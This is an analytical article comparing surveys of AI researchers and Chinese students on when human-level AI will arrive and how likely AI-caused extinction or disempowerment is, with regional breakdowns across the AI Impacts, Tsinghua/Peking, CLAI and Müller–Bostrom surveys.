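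For trust, unlike timelines, Zhang and colleagues included both place of first degree and place of work in one regression. Averaged over all the organizations, American graduates gave ratings 0.36 points lower than Chinese graduates, and European graduates 0.32 points lower. Working in the United States instead of China made almost no difference (0.005 points). Trust seems to have depended more on where people studied than on where they worked, although the workplace estimate is imprecise because so few respondents worked in China. Chinese graduates rated most organizations higher, including the European Union and the United Nations, so part of the difference could come from a habit of choosing higher numbers. That habit would not explain why they rated the US government and military lower than American graduates did.

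## The 2022 and 2023 surveys: earlier timelines and a higher extinction estimate among Asian graduates

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023, and in both years Asian graduates again expected HLMI sooner than North American graduates. The 2023 survey also produced the first published regional comparison of catastrophe estimates in the series. The median answer to the extinction question was 10% among Asian graduates and 5% among North Americans and Europeans. But when respondents split 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% among both Asian graduates and everyone else.

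### Two larger samples

The 2022 survey went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The organizers shared the list with another survey team, so they contacted a random half, about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 (17%) responded, and nearly three quarters of those finished. This is too few for some regional comparisons. For example, only 149 people answered the open-ended extinction question. If regional shares were the same as in 2023, about 58 of them were Asian graduates and 38 were North American graduates.

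AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions they had received before. This panel could show whether Asian graduates had changed their minds, because the comparison wouldn't depend on who published in a given year. But the results page has no regional figures for either the panel or the main sample.

In 2023 the organizers added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, contacted everyone on the list instead of half, and offered $50 for taking part. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 responded, and 95% of those finished. The added venues made little difference to the overall forecast. Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI forecasts of researchers from the two original conferences and those from the new venues reached 50% about three months apart.

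The regional comparison of HLMI forecasts covers 624 Asian graduates, 499 Europeans, 414 North Americans and 72 people from other regions. About 100 more people gave a forecast but are not in any regional group. The Asian group is nine times as large as in 2016. It may include some Middle Eastern graduates, but this probably matters little, since their forecasts in 2016 were about as early as Asian graduates'.

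### The gap in timelines: 44 years and 11 years

In 2023, Asian graduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than graduates of all other regions combined. The table sets this beside the earlier results.

| Survey | Asian graduates | Compared with | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68 | 64 North American graduates | 44 years (30 against 74) |
| 2019 | 94 | 67 North American graduates | Timelines about 38% shorter in a regression; no dates |
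| 2022 | Not published | North American graduates | "Significantly sooner"; no figure |
| 2023 | 624 | 985 graduates of all other regions | 11 years |

The 2019 survey used a weaker definition of human-level AI, and AI Impacts warns that much of its data is not directly comparable with the rest of the series. The 2016 and 2023 surveys used the same definition, but their gaps of 44 and 11 years compare Asian graduates with different groups, so they do not show that the gap shrank by three quarters. The 2016 comparison is with North Americans, who had the latest forecasts that year. The 2023 comparison is with a mixed group, about half of it European, and European forecasts in 2016 were between those of Asian and North American graduates.

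The size of the 2016 gap depends heavily on which group Asian graduates are compared with. The forecast for all respondents reached 50% after 45 years, and the forecast for Asian graduates after 30. Asian graduates made up about a third of the sample. If the overall date is treated as an average of the two groups' dates weighted by size, which is only approximately right, the forecast for everyone else would have reached 50% after about 52 years. The gap between Asian graduates and everyone else was therefore roughly 22 years, half the figure that the press reported.

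In 2023, the overall forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 24 years, and Asian graduates made up 39% of the regional sample. With a gap of 11 years, the same method gives about 17 years for Asian graduates and 28 for everyone else. Everyone else expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as Asian graduates, compared with about 1.7 times in 2016. The gap in years halved because researchers in general came to expect HLMI much sooner, but the ratio hardly changed. This fits Grace and colleagues' remark that regional differences were among the patterns that stayed constant over the years.

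The gap between Asian and North American graduates in 2023 was probably more than 11 years, if European forecasts still fell between the two. Grace and colleagues write that Asian graduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than North Americans in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but for 2022 and 2023 they don't give the gap in years or the test they used. If individual forecasts vary about as much as they did in 2016, the 2023 groups are large enough to estimate the ratio of North American to Asian timelines to within about 16% either way. The 2016 regression could only narrow the ratio to between 1.9 and 4.3.

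The 11-year figure is more reliable than the 44-year one in that it depends less on extending curves beyond people's answers. Both groups' forecasts seem to have reached 50% within 40 years, the last date in the fixed-years version of the question. But Grace and colleagues did not adjust the figure for other traits, whereas the 2016 and 2019 regressions did. They found no significant effect of citations or time in the field on timelines, but those comparisons included only 229 and 208 people.

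In their preprint, Grace and colleagues reported that respondents as a whole gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. Reaching either milestone sooner would support shorter timelines, but it would not show which region's graduates are the better forecasters, because the survey team did not publish these forecasts by region. Nor would it bear directly on the chance of catastrophe.

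### Two questions about risk, two different results

The table shows the regional medians for both 2023 questions about catastrophe. Europe has no separate row in the published results for the long-run outcome question, so "other regions" presumably includes it there.

| Median answer, 2023 | Asia | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction question** | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe only) |
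| **Long-run outcome question** | | | |
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Asian graduates seem more worried than North Americans on the extinction question. They seem more hopeful on the long-run outcome question, where they gave more probability to both kinds of good outcome, less to "on balance bad", and the same to "extremely bad".

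A difference in who answered can't explain this, because almost everyone answered both questions. The explanation must lie in the questions themselves or in the use of medians to summarize the answers.

Grace and colleagues write that region affected the answers "somewhat", but they cite the similarity of answers across regions as evidence that most AI researchers see a non-trivial risk. That is a fair reading of medians of 5% and 10%, but it leaves open whether Asian graduates really are more worried.

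### How one difference in opinion could produce both results

The same fairly small difference in opinion could produce a gap on the extinction question and none on the long-run outcome question. Answers to both questions tend to be round numbers, and a group's median reaches 10% once half its members answer 10% or more. On the open-ended extinction question, 47% of all respondents answered 10% or more, so a region only slightly more worried than average would have a median of 10%. On the long-run outcome question, only 38% gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or more, so a region would have to differ much more from the average for its median to change.

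The table shows what would follow if the share of Asian graduates answering 10% or more were seven percentage points higher than everyone else's on both questions. The first column of figures is from the survey, and the others are hypothetical.

| Share answering 10% or more | All respondents | Asian graduates | Everyone else | Medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction question (open-ended) | 47% | 51% | 44% | 10% and 5% |
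| Long-run outcome question ("extremely bad") | 38% | 42% | 35% | 5% and 5% |

The same seven-point difference would double the median on one question and leave it unchanged on the other, but the real difference could have been smaller or much larger. On the long-run outcome question, the equal medians rule out only a gap of about 20 points or more, which would have raised the Asian median to 10%.

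The smallest possible difference between regions also depends on which version of the extinction question the regional medians come from, which Grace and colleagues don't say. If they combined all three versions, the overall share answering 10% or more is still about 47%, and the calculation hardly changes. If they used only the loss-of-control version, the overall share was 51%, so the regions could have differed by very little. If they used only the 100-year version, the overall share was 41%, so the share among Asian graduates must have been at least nine points higher for their median to reach 10%.

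### Differences between the questions

Unlike the other question, the long-run outcome question required answers to total 100%, which may have lowered Asian graduates' estimates for bad outcomes more than other groups'. Asian graduates assigned more probability to the two good outcomes than North Americans did, so they may have had less left for the bad ones. For this to explain the result, the reduction would have to affect "extremely bad" as well as "on balance bad", and medians can't show whether it did.

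In each region, the medians for the five outcomes add up to only 75% to 80%, although each respondent's answers added up to 100%, so the medians don't represent the answers of one typical person. A median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are, so it leaves out much of the probability from people who put most of theirs on one outcome. Regional means would include it. Without them, it is unclear whether Asian graduates gave "extremely bad" more or less probability on average than others did.

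The questions also differ in scope, since only the long-run outcome question is limited to the effects of HLMI. A researcher who thinks less capable AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, might include that risk only when answering the extinction question. This could explain the regional difference only if the view were more common among Asian graduates, and the survey's published results don't show whether it is.

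The extinction question mentions "severe disempowerment" of humanity, which the other question does not. Some respondents may think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI and still live well. They would count this outcome in the extinction question but perhaps not as "extremely bad" in the other. If more Asian graduates thought this way, they could give a higher extinction estimate and also be more hopeful about the long run. This would explain the whole pattern, but there is no direct evidence for it. Reading the questions in a second language could also have affected how respondents understood "severe disempowerment".

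Another possibility is that Asian graduates had more extreme expectations in both directions. Among respondents, 64% gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. A group that expects HLMI to change the world more dramatically could give higher probabilities to both flourishing and extinction. The Asian medians partly fit this explanation. They are higher for "extremely good" and lower for "on balance bad", but they are also higher for "on balance good", which is not an extreme.

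People who had thought more about the question, regardless of region, showed almost the same pattern as Asian graduates. Those who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. On the long-run outcome question, they also gave a higher median to "extremely good" (15% against 10%), but both groups gave 5% to "extremely bad". This similarity makes explanations specific to Asia less necessary and suggests that the extinction question picks up differences in worry that the median for "extremely bad" does not.

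It also raises the possibility that Asian graduates had thought more about AI's effects, or were more likely to say that they had. Grace and colleagues do not report how much thought graduates from each region had given the subject.

Their figures for respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines are inconsistent. One table gives this group a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, but another shows 71% of the group giving a probability above 10%, which would put the median above 10%. Either the two tables define the group differently or one of them contains a mistake. The table with the 5% median also contains the regional medians for the long-run outcome question, so those are worth checking independently against the data.

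### Could shorter timelines explain the higher extinction estimate?

Asian graduates expected HLMI sooner and gave a higher extinction estimate. Expecting HLMI sooner can raise answers to the 100-year version of the extinction question, but with typical forecasts the effect is too small to explain a doubling of the estimate.

For a researcher who gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities version of the timing question, including a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, the fitted curve reaches about 99% by year 100. If a second researcher expects everything to take 1.6 times as long, roughly the 2023 difference between everyone else and Asian graduates, the second curve reaches about 94%. If both think HLMI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, they would answer the 100-year version with 9.9% and 9.4%.

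Even if the second researcher expected everything to take 2.9 times as long, which was the ratio between North Americans and Asians in the 2016 regression, the answer would fall only to about 7.5%. The effect is stronger for people who doubt that HLMI will arrive this century, so it could matter more if many North American graduates had such doubts.

Timelines could also matter apart from this arithmetic, because someone who expects HLMI in 17 years instead of 28 may think that researchers and governments will have too little time to make it safe. They would then consider HLMI itself more dangerous, so they should also give a higher probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in the long-run question. The regional medians for that question are equal, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since equal medians could hide a fairly large difference.

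The change between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence of whether shorter timelines raise extinction estimates. If they did so by much, the 2023 respondents should have given higher estimates, because the overall forecast for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24. The 2022 respondents therefore expected to wait about 1.5 times as long as the 2023 respondents, which is close to the ratio between everyone else and Asian graduates in 2023. But Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that the median extinction estimates did not move, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for the open-ended version of the question and from 20.5% to 19.4% for the loss-of-control version.

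This comparison is limited because the 2022 groups were small and much else happened between the surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and a surge in public debate about AI risk. Another change in opinion could have canceled out the effect of shorter timelines. Even so, neither the arithmetic nor the change over time gives much reason to think timelines explain the regional difference in extinction estimates.

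### Checks that the public data would allow

The published comparison of extinction estimates is one sentence in an appendix. Grace and colleagues don't say which version of the question it uses, how many people were in each regional group or how much their answers varied, and they report no statistical test or margin of error. They give no figure for graduates from regions other than Asia, Europe and North America. They also don't say whether Asian and other graduates differed in how much priority they wanted for AI safety research, or in how they rated the survey's eleven worrying scenarios.

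The AI Impacts results page doesn't fill these gaps, since it reports the extinction answers only for all regions together. But it links to the full set of anonymized responses. AI Impacts has also released Adamczewski's software for analyzing them, which its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes as open for anyone to use. Adamczewski's reanalysis focuses on how to fit and combine the timeline forecasts. AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published regional results from its 2024 round.

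If the anonymized file includes each respondent's undergraduate region, an analyst could start by calculating the share of each region answering 10% or more, separately for each version of the extinction question. This would show whether the medians of 10% and 5% reflect a large difference in opinion or a difference of only a few percentage points in those shares. Comparing each person's extinction estimate with their answer for "extremely bad" would show whether Asian graduates lowered their numbers more than others did when the total had to be 100%.

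An analyst could test whether timelines explain the regional difference by running two regressions on the extinction estimates of everyone who gave an HLMI forecast. The first would include region and question version, and the second would add the year in which each person's forecast reached 50%. If Asian graduates gave higher estimates because they expected HLMI sooner, the regional difference should shrink in the second regression and be larger in the 100-year version of the question than in the open-ended one. The comparison between versions would be less precise, because only about 155 of the Asian and 100 of the North American graduates who gave an HLMI forecast would have answered the 100-year version.

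## Surveys carried out inside China

No published survey seems to report what probability AI researchers living in China give to human extinction from AI. The 10% median for Asian graduates in 2023 can't be used instead, because that group includes graduates from all over Asia, many of whom have probably moved abroad. In the 2019 survey, only 12% of respondents worked anywhere in Asia.

A newer survey reached more people in China, but still not many. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) presents their analysis of 4,260 responses. Of the 3,765 people who named the country they worked in, 8% (about 300) named China and 25% the United States. The researchers offered the questionnaire only in English and didn't ask for a probability of extinction.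 They don't report separate results for China.

Surveys run inside China reach people the international surveys miss. But most of their respondents work or study outside AI, and none of the main surveys asks for a probability.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024, 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities answered questions about the risks of AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief*, explain that they recruited the students through "Treehole", the name of an online forum at each university that only current students can use. They paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) and used internet addresses to exclude outsiders. One university supplied 510 students and the other 518. (The article's summary gives Peking University the larger number, and its note on methods gives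 it to Tsinghua.)

The participants were students, not AI researchers. The forums serve each entire university, and Corvino and Li don't report what the participants studied, so the answers of students who might go on to work in AI can't be separated from the rest.

The questionnaire was in Chinese. Corvino and Li took many of the questions from polls of American adults, especially one by the research group Rethink Priorities, so they could compare the answers. Some terms had no literal equivalent, so "transformative AI", for example, became "frontier AI", a more common phrase in Chinese. The table gives the main results, with percentages rounded.

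| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |
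| AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |

(The article's opening summary gives 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation. These seem to be the ends of 85.31% and 60.7%, with the first digits missing.)

The students' optimism matches earlier polling. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Someone can think this and still consider a catastrophe fairly likely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

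About 61% of the students disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. This isn't an estimate of catastrophe either, because a student who thinks cooperation is necessary may be very worried or not worried at all, depending on whether they expect it to happen.

Support for regulation is also strong in the United States. Corvino and Li cite one poll in which 82% of American adults supported regulating AI, although other polls found 70% and 55% in favor of a federal regulator. They also note that the students' answers on regulation and cooperation match their government's position, so reluctance to express dissent may have influenced those answers.

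The students differed more from Americans on support for a pause. 35% of the students supported one, compared with between 51% and 61% of American adults in polls from 2023. But those polls took place about a year before the student survey, soon after an open letter had put the idea in the news. The comparison is also between students at elite universities and adults of all ages and levels of education. American students at similar universities might also be less keen on a pause than the American public.

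The question in the last row of the table is the closest to one about catastrophe, but the answers are hard to interpret. Students were asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could threaten extinction. It isn't clear how they would classify a student who thought the chance was 10% but didn't worry about it. Corvino and Li compare the 17% with a YouGov poll in which 44% of American adults said that extinction from AI was very or somewhat likely. Since one question was about worry and the other about likelihood, the gap may not reflect a difference in opinion.

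### Why AI can rank last and still get 10%

The students also ranked the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. It got the fewest first-place votes and the lowest overall score.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 10% median among Asian graduates in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because a ranking of threats by likelihood doesn't show how likely people think each one is. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities for two people.

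| Cause of extinction | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 14% | 0.4% |
| Pandemic | 13% | 0.3% |
| Climate change | 12% | 0.2% |
| Natural disaster | 11% | 0.1% |
| Misaligned AI | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 60% | 2% |

The first person ranks AI last and the second ranks it first, although the first thinks extinction from AI is ten times as likely.

But the first person's numbers are rather extreme. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the five probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Anyone who gives misaligned AI 10% and ranks it last must give each of the other four causes more than 10%, and so must think extinction is more likely than not. Presumably few students believe that. If their answers were consistent, most students who ranked AI last would have given it less than a 10% chance of causing extinction.

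A student who ranked AI last could still answer 10% to the AI Impacts question, because it covers severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Suppose a student gives AI a 2% chance of wiping out humanity and a further 8% chance of permanently disempowering it. The student would answer 10% to the AI Impacts question but would rank AI last as long as every other cause of extinction got more than 2%. The total chance of extinction could then be as low as about 11%, much less extreme than 60%. Also, the only AI risk on the students' list was misaligned AI. If a terrorist used AI to design a deadly virus, a student might count the result as a pandemic, while a researcher answering the AI Impacts question would probably count it as a catastrophe caused by AI.

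Ranks also depend on what else is on the list. The students put extinction from AI at the bottom of one list, but they placed existential risk near the top when another question asked them to rank the risks of AI itself by how much each concerned them. It got the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, and came third in overall score, behind both surveillance and misinformation.

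Corvino and Li note that American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the low ranking in China isn't evidence of a difference between the two countries.

For the international study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Even with practical precautions in place, the experts on average gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Harm on that scale is far less than extinction. Unlike the five causes of extinction, several of these catastrophes could happen, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

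The same problem arises when a survey asks only for people's greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, and they present this result as a corrective to the attention long-term risks receive. But a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still name misinformation because it is already doing harm. The 3% is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' finding that 47% answered 10% or more to its open-ended extinction question.

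O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts approach for a different reason. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This is a good reason not to treat a median of 10% as a measurement of the danger, but a weaker reason not to ask for probabilities at all, since rankings and lists of worries can't replace them.

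According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, gave loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low priority". The academy rated the severity as very high but the near-term likelihood as low.

### The 2021 survey on strong AI

An earlier Chinese survey included a sizeable number of AI specialists and asked them directly about existential risk. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), a Beijing research group led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped to run it. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses from May to July 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT. Zeng and Sun see the early date as an advantage because public debate had not yet shaped people's views of strong AI.

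About 29% of the respondents worked in AI, 146 of them as scholars and 152 in technical research and development. The rest came from other natural sciences, the humanities and social sciences, and other occupations. Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire online and spread it through the messaging app WeChat, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part. Chinese AI and computing organizations also invited 63 experts, who held fellowships or similar honors.

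Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to mean AI that can do everything humans can, including AI that surpasses them in every respect. This is close to HLMI, except that strong AI doesn't have to be cheaper than human workers.

- More than 76% of those working in AI thought strong AI was achievable.
- 77% of all respondents thought it should be developed.
- 69% thought it could live in harmony with humans.
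- 68% thought it posed an existential risk to humans.

Among the honored experts, 72% thought AI posed an existential risk, which matches 44 out of 61 answers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the experts' view can't be distinguished from everyone else's. Across the whole survey, people working in AI were less likely than others to see an existential risk.

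The 68% figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. Someone who thinks strong AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity and someone who thinks the chance is 60% can both say that it poses an existential risk. The figure therefore can't be compared with the 10% median from AI Impacts, and it doesn't show that Chinese respondents were more worried.

The survey does show that many respondents were both hopeful and worried. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have thought both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it should be developed, because 68% and 77% add up to 145%. Asian graduates showed a similar combination in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

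Respondents may have thought the risks were controllable, as Concordia, a Beijing AI safety organization, suggested in an October 2023 report summarized in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The 69% who expected harmony between humans and strong AI give this some support. But when Zeng and Sun asked respondents to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Respondents may instead have thought that the benefits justified the risk, or that someone would build strong AI anyway.

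In 2021, 68% of respondents said that strong AI posed an existential risk, but three years later only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race. Much of the difference could come from the questions. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, whereas the students were asked about AI in general, and a third of them doubted that it would ever become more intelligent than humans. Saying that something poses a risk is also a weaker claim than saying that one is worried about it. The two surveys recruited different kinds of people, so neither figure represents a general Chinese view.

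#### What it found about timing

When Zeng and Sun asked when strong AI would arrive, the most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They report that 89% of respondents expected it "after 2120" or earlier, a total that includes everyone who chose any date. The other 11% presumably thought it would never arrive or didn't answer. Corvino and Li misread this result as around 90% of respondents believing that strong AI would appear only after 2120.

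Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts elsewhere, but their comparison doesn't show which group expected it sooner. They compare the 89% of their respondents who expected strong AI at some point with Toby Walsh's survey, in which AI experts gave a median date of 2109 for a 90% chance of human-level AI. The 89% is a share of respondents, not a probability that they assigned to strong AI by some date, so it isn't comparable to Walsh's 90%.

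The survey doesn't contradict the finding that Asian graduates have shorter timelines. Its most common answer, 2050, is close to 2044, the year when Chinese graduates' aggregate forecast reached 50% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. But these are different kinds of figures, so their similarity isn't strong evidence that the two groups agreed.

### The 2023 survey on pausing AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within a week, CLAI and a partner institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (CAIEG), had surveyed 566 people across China anonymously online. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the results.

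About 27% supported the pause proposed in the letter, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models. The total of 33% was almost the same as the 35% support among students a year later. Another 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. More of the students opposed a pause, which may be because they couldn't answer that it would be ineffective.

In the survey, 46% of people working on large AI models opposed a pause, but 81% thought that every large model used in public services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Among other AI and machine-learning researchers, 93% supported such a framework. The group working on large models was probably small, since both of its percentages fit a group of 70 people (32 and 57 of them).

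These answers are about policy, and people can support or oppose a pause for different reasons. Some supporters mentioned threats to human existence, but others mentioned unemployment, misuse or a lack of openness. An opponent might think the danger is small, or think it is large but expect other countries to continue anyway. CLAI and CAIEG found that 86% of all respondents expected further work on large models to be good for society, so opposition to a pause may have reflected the expected benefits more than a judgment about extinction.

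### The missing estimate

Other surveys in China don't provide AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe either. In March 2024, a survey by the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63% of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to a loss of control, but the outlet didn't make clear what "loss of control" meant. More than two thirds of respondents were under 35. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared how 60 people in China and 52 in Germany rated the risks and benefits of AI. The Chinese participants gave misuse by criminals the highest possible risk rating, well above their rating for AI surpassing human intelligence. However, the participants weren't a sample of AI researchers, and their risk ratings weren't probabilities.

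Research on Chinese developers has concentrated on more immediate problems than catastrophe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes one that compared practitioners in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw it as a way to reduce income gaps between regions. These views don't show how likely either group considers extinction.

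*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a collection of public statements, describes an influential minority of Chinese scholars as concerned about existential risk. Unlike a survey, it can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, including some from Chinese developers, the open-ended AI Impacts question. The Chinese models gave somewhat higher extinction estimates than the American ones, after adjustment for price, release date and other differences. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, so they aren't evidence of what Chinese researchers think.

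A survey could fill this gap by adding one question. If O'Donovan and colleagues had included the extinction question, and all of the roughly 300 respondents working in China had answered it, they could have estimated the share who put the probability at 10% or more to within about six percentage points. That margin assumes the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers in China, which is doubtful for a survey in English. AI Impacts may already have some relevant answers, since it used internet addresses in 2023 to work out which countries respondents were in. But it hasn't published extinction estimates by country of residence, and it may not have kept the locations with the answers.

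## A Greek sample from 2012–13 and evidence from other countries

In a 2012–13 survey, 26 Greek AI researchers gave a mean probability of 6% for an existential catastrophe. The mean for the whole survey, which also covered three international groups, was 18%. The gap may not be a national difference, because highly cited AI researchers in the same survey, many of them in the United States, gave a mean of 8%.

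### Four groups of experts

The figures come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The two philosophers sent a short online questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined human-level AI as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". They abbreviated this to HLMI, which the AI Impacts surveys use for a more demanding standard.

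| Group | Whom they asked | Invited | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory conference | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki | 88 | 43 (49%) |
| General-AI conferences | Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, in Oxford in December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) |
| Greek association | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, through its mailing list | About 250 | 26 (10%) |
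| Most-cited authors | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) |

The 170 replies may come from fewer than 170 people, because anyone who belonged to two groups counted in both.

Müller and Bostrom describe the theory group as often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, and the general-AI group as committed to building machines with broad abilities. They didn't choose the other two groups for their interest in the subject. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The most-cited authors were older and more senior than the average academic.

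In the table below, the dates and the probabilities for superintelligence are medians, while the probabilities for the five outcomes are means. Superintelligence here means machines that greatly outperform every human in most professions.

| | Greek | Most cited | Theory | General AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI** | | | | | |
| 10% chance by | 2020 | 2024 | 2023 | 2022 | 2022 |
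| 50% chance by | 2050 | 2050 | 2048 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% chance by | 2093 | 2070 | 2080 | 2065 | 2075 |
| **Superintelligence after human-level AI** | | | | | |
| Within 2 years | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Within 30 years | 55% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| **Long-run outcome of human-level AI** | | | | | |
| Extremely good | 31% | 20% | 17% | 28% | 24% |
| On balance good | 30% | 40% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
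| More or less neutral | 20% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 6% | 8% | 18% | 24% | 18% |

### Why the Greek answers don't show a national difference

On most of these questions, the Greek researchers were close to the most-cited authors. Both groups gave 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of it. Their probabilities for the two good outcomes add up to 61% and 60%. Their means for existential catastrophe are also close to the means for "extremely bad" in the later conference surveys, which were 7% in 2019 and 9% in 2023. (The regional figures from 2023 are medians, so the Greek 6% can't be set beside the 5% for European graduates.)

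The two groups recruited at conferences gave much higher mean estimates for existential catastrophe, 18% and 24%, than the other groups. Interest in general AI may explain this better than the split Müller and Bostrom see between theoretical and technical groups, because they report that the vast majority of people at the Oxford conferences did technical work. People who travel to a conference on general AI presumably take both its promise and its dangers more seriously than most researchers do. The Oxford group also supplied 42% of all replies, so comparing the Greek 6% with the overall 18% largely means comparing the Greek group with people who had just attended those conferences.

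The Greek group does stand out on two answers. Its median date for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 23 years later than the most-cited authors', and it gave an "extremely good" outcome a probability of 31%, compared with their 20%. With 26 people in the Greek group, neither difference is reliable. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and the Greek dates for a 90% chance had a mean of 2292 and a standard deviation of 675 years, while the most-cited authors' mean was 2168. The 124-year difference between the means is smaller than its standard error of roughly 150 years.

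Medians are less sensitive to extreme answers, but the approximate 95% range for a median of 26 answers still runs from the eighth-earliest answer to the eighth-latest. These figures also leave out people who ticked "never". For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 did so, and Müller and Bostrom don't say how many of them were Greek.

The small gap in catastrophe estimates is even more sensitive to individual answers. If one Greek respondent had answered 50% instead of 0%, the group's mean would have risen by almost two percentage points, nearly enough to match the most-cited authors' mean.

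Even a much larger gap would be weak evidence about Greece, because no two groups in the survey differ only in country. The Greek members and the most-cited authors also differ in seniority, and Müller and Bostrom contacted the Greek members through a mailing list but sent the most-cited authors personal letters. The Greek members and the Oxford participants also differ in their interest in general AI and in their connection to Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted the Oxford conferences about ten days before sending the questionnaire.

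Nobody can separate these influences, because the form had questions about respondents' discipline and expertise but not their country. The responses don't show where the 26 Greek members lived or how many Greeks were in the other groups. The theory group probably included some, since that conference took place in Thessaloniki.

The views of the nine in ten members of the Greek association who didn't reply are unknown. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents from the theory and most-cited groups to answer, and three did. They didn't try this with the Greek group, partly because they had no record of who had replied and partly because its answers looked very similar to the most-cited authors'. A better test of national differences would be to send the same letter to AI associations in several countries and compare members of similar seniority.

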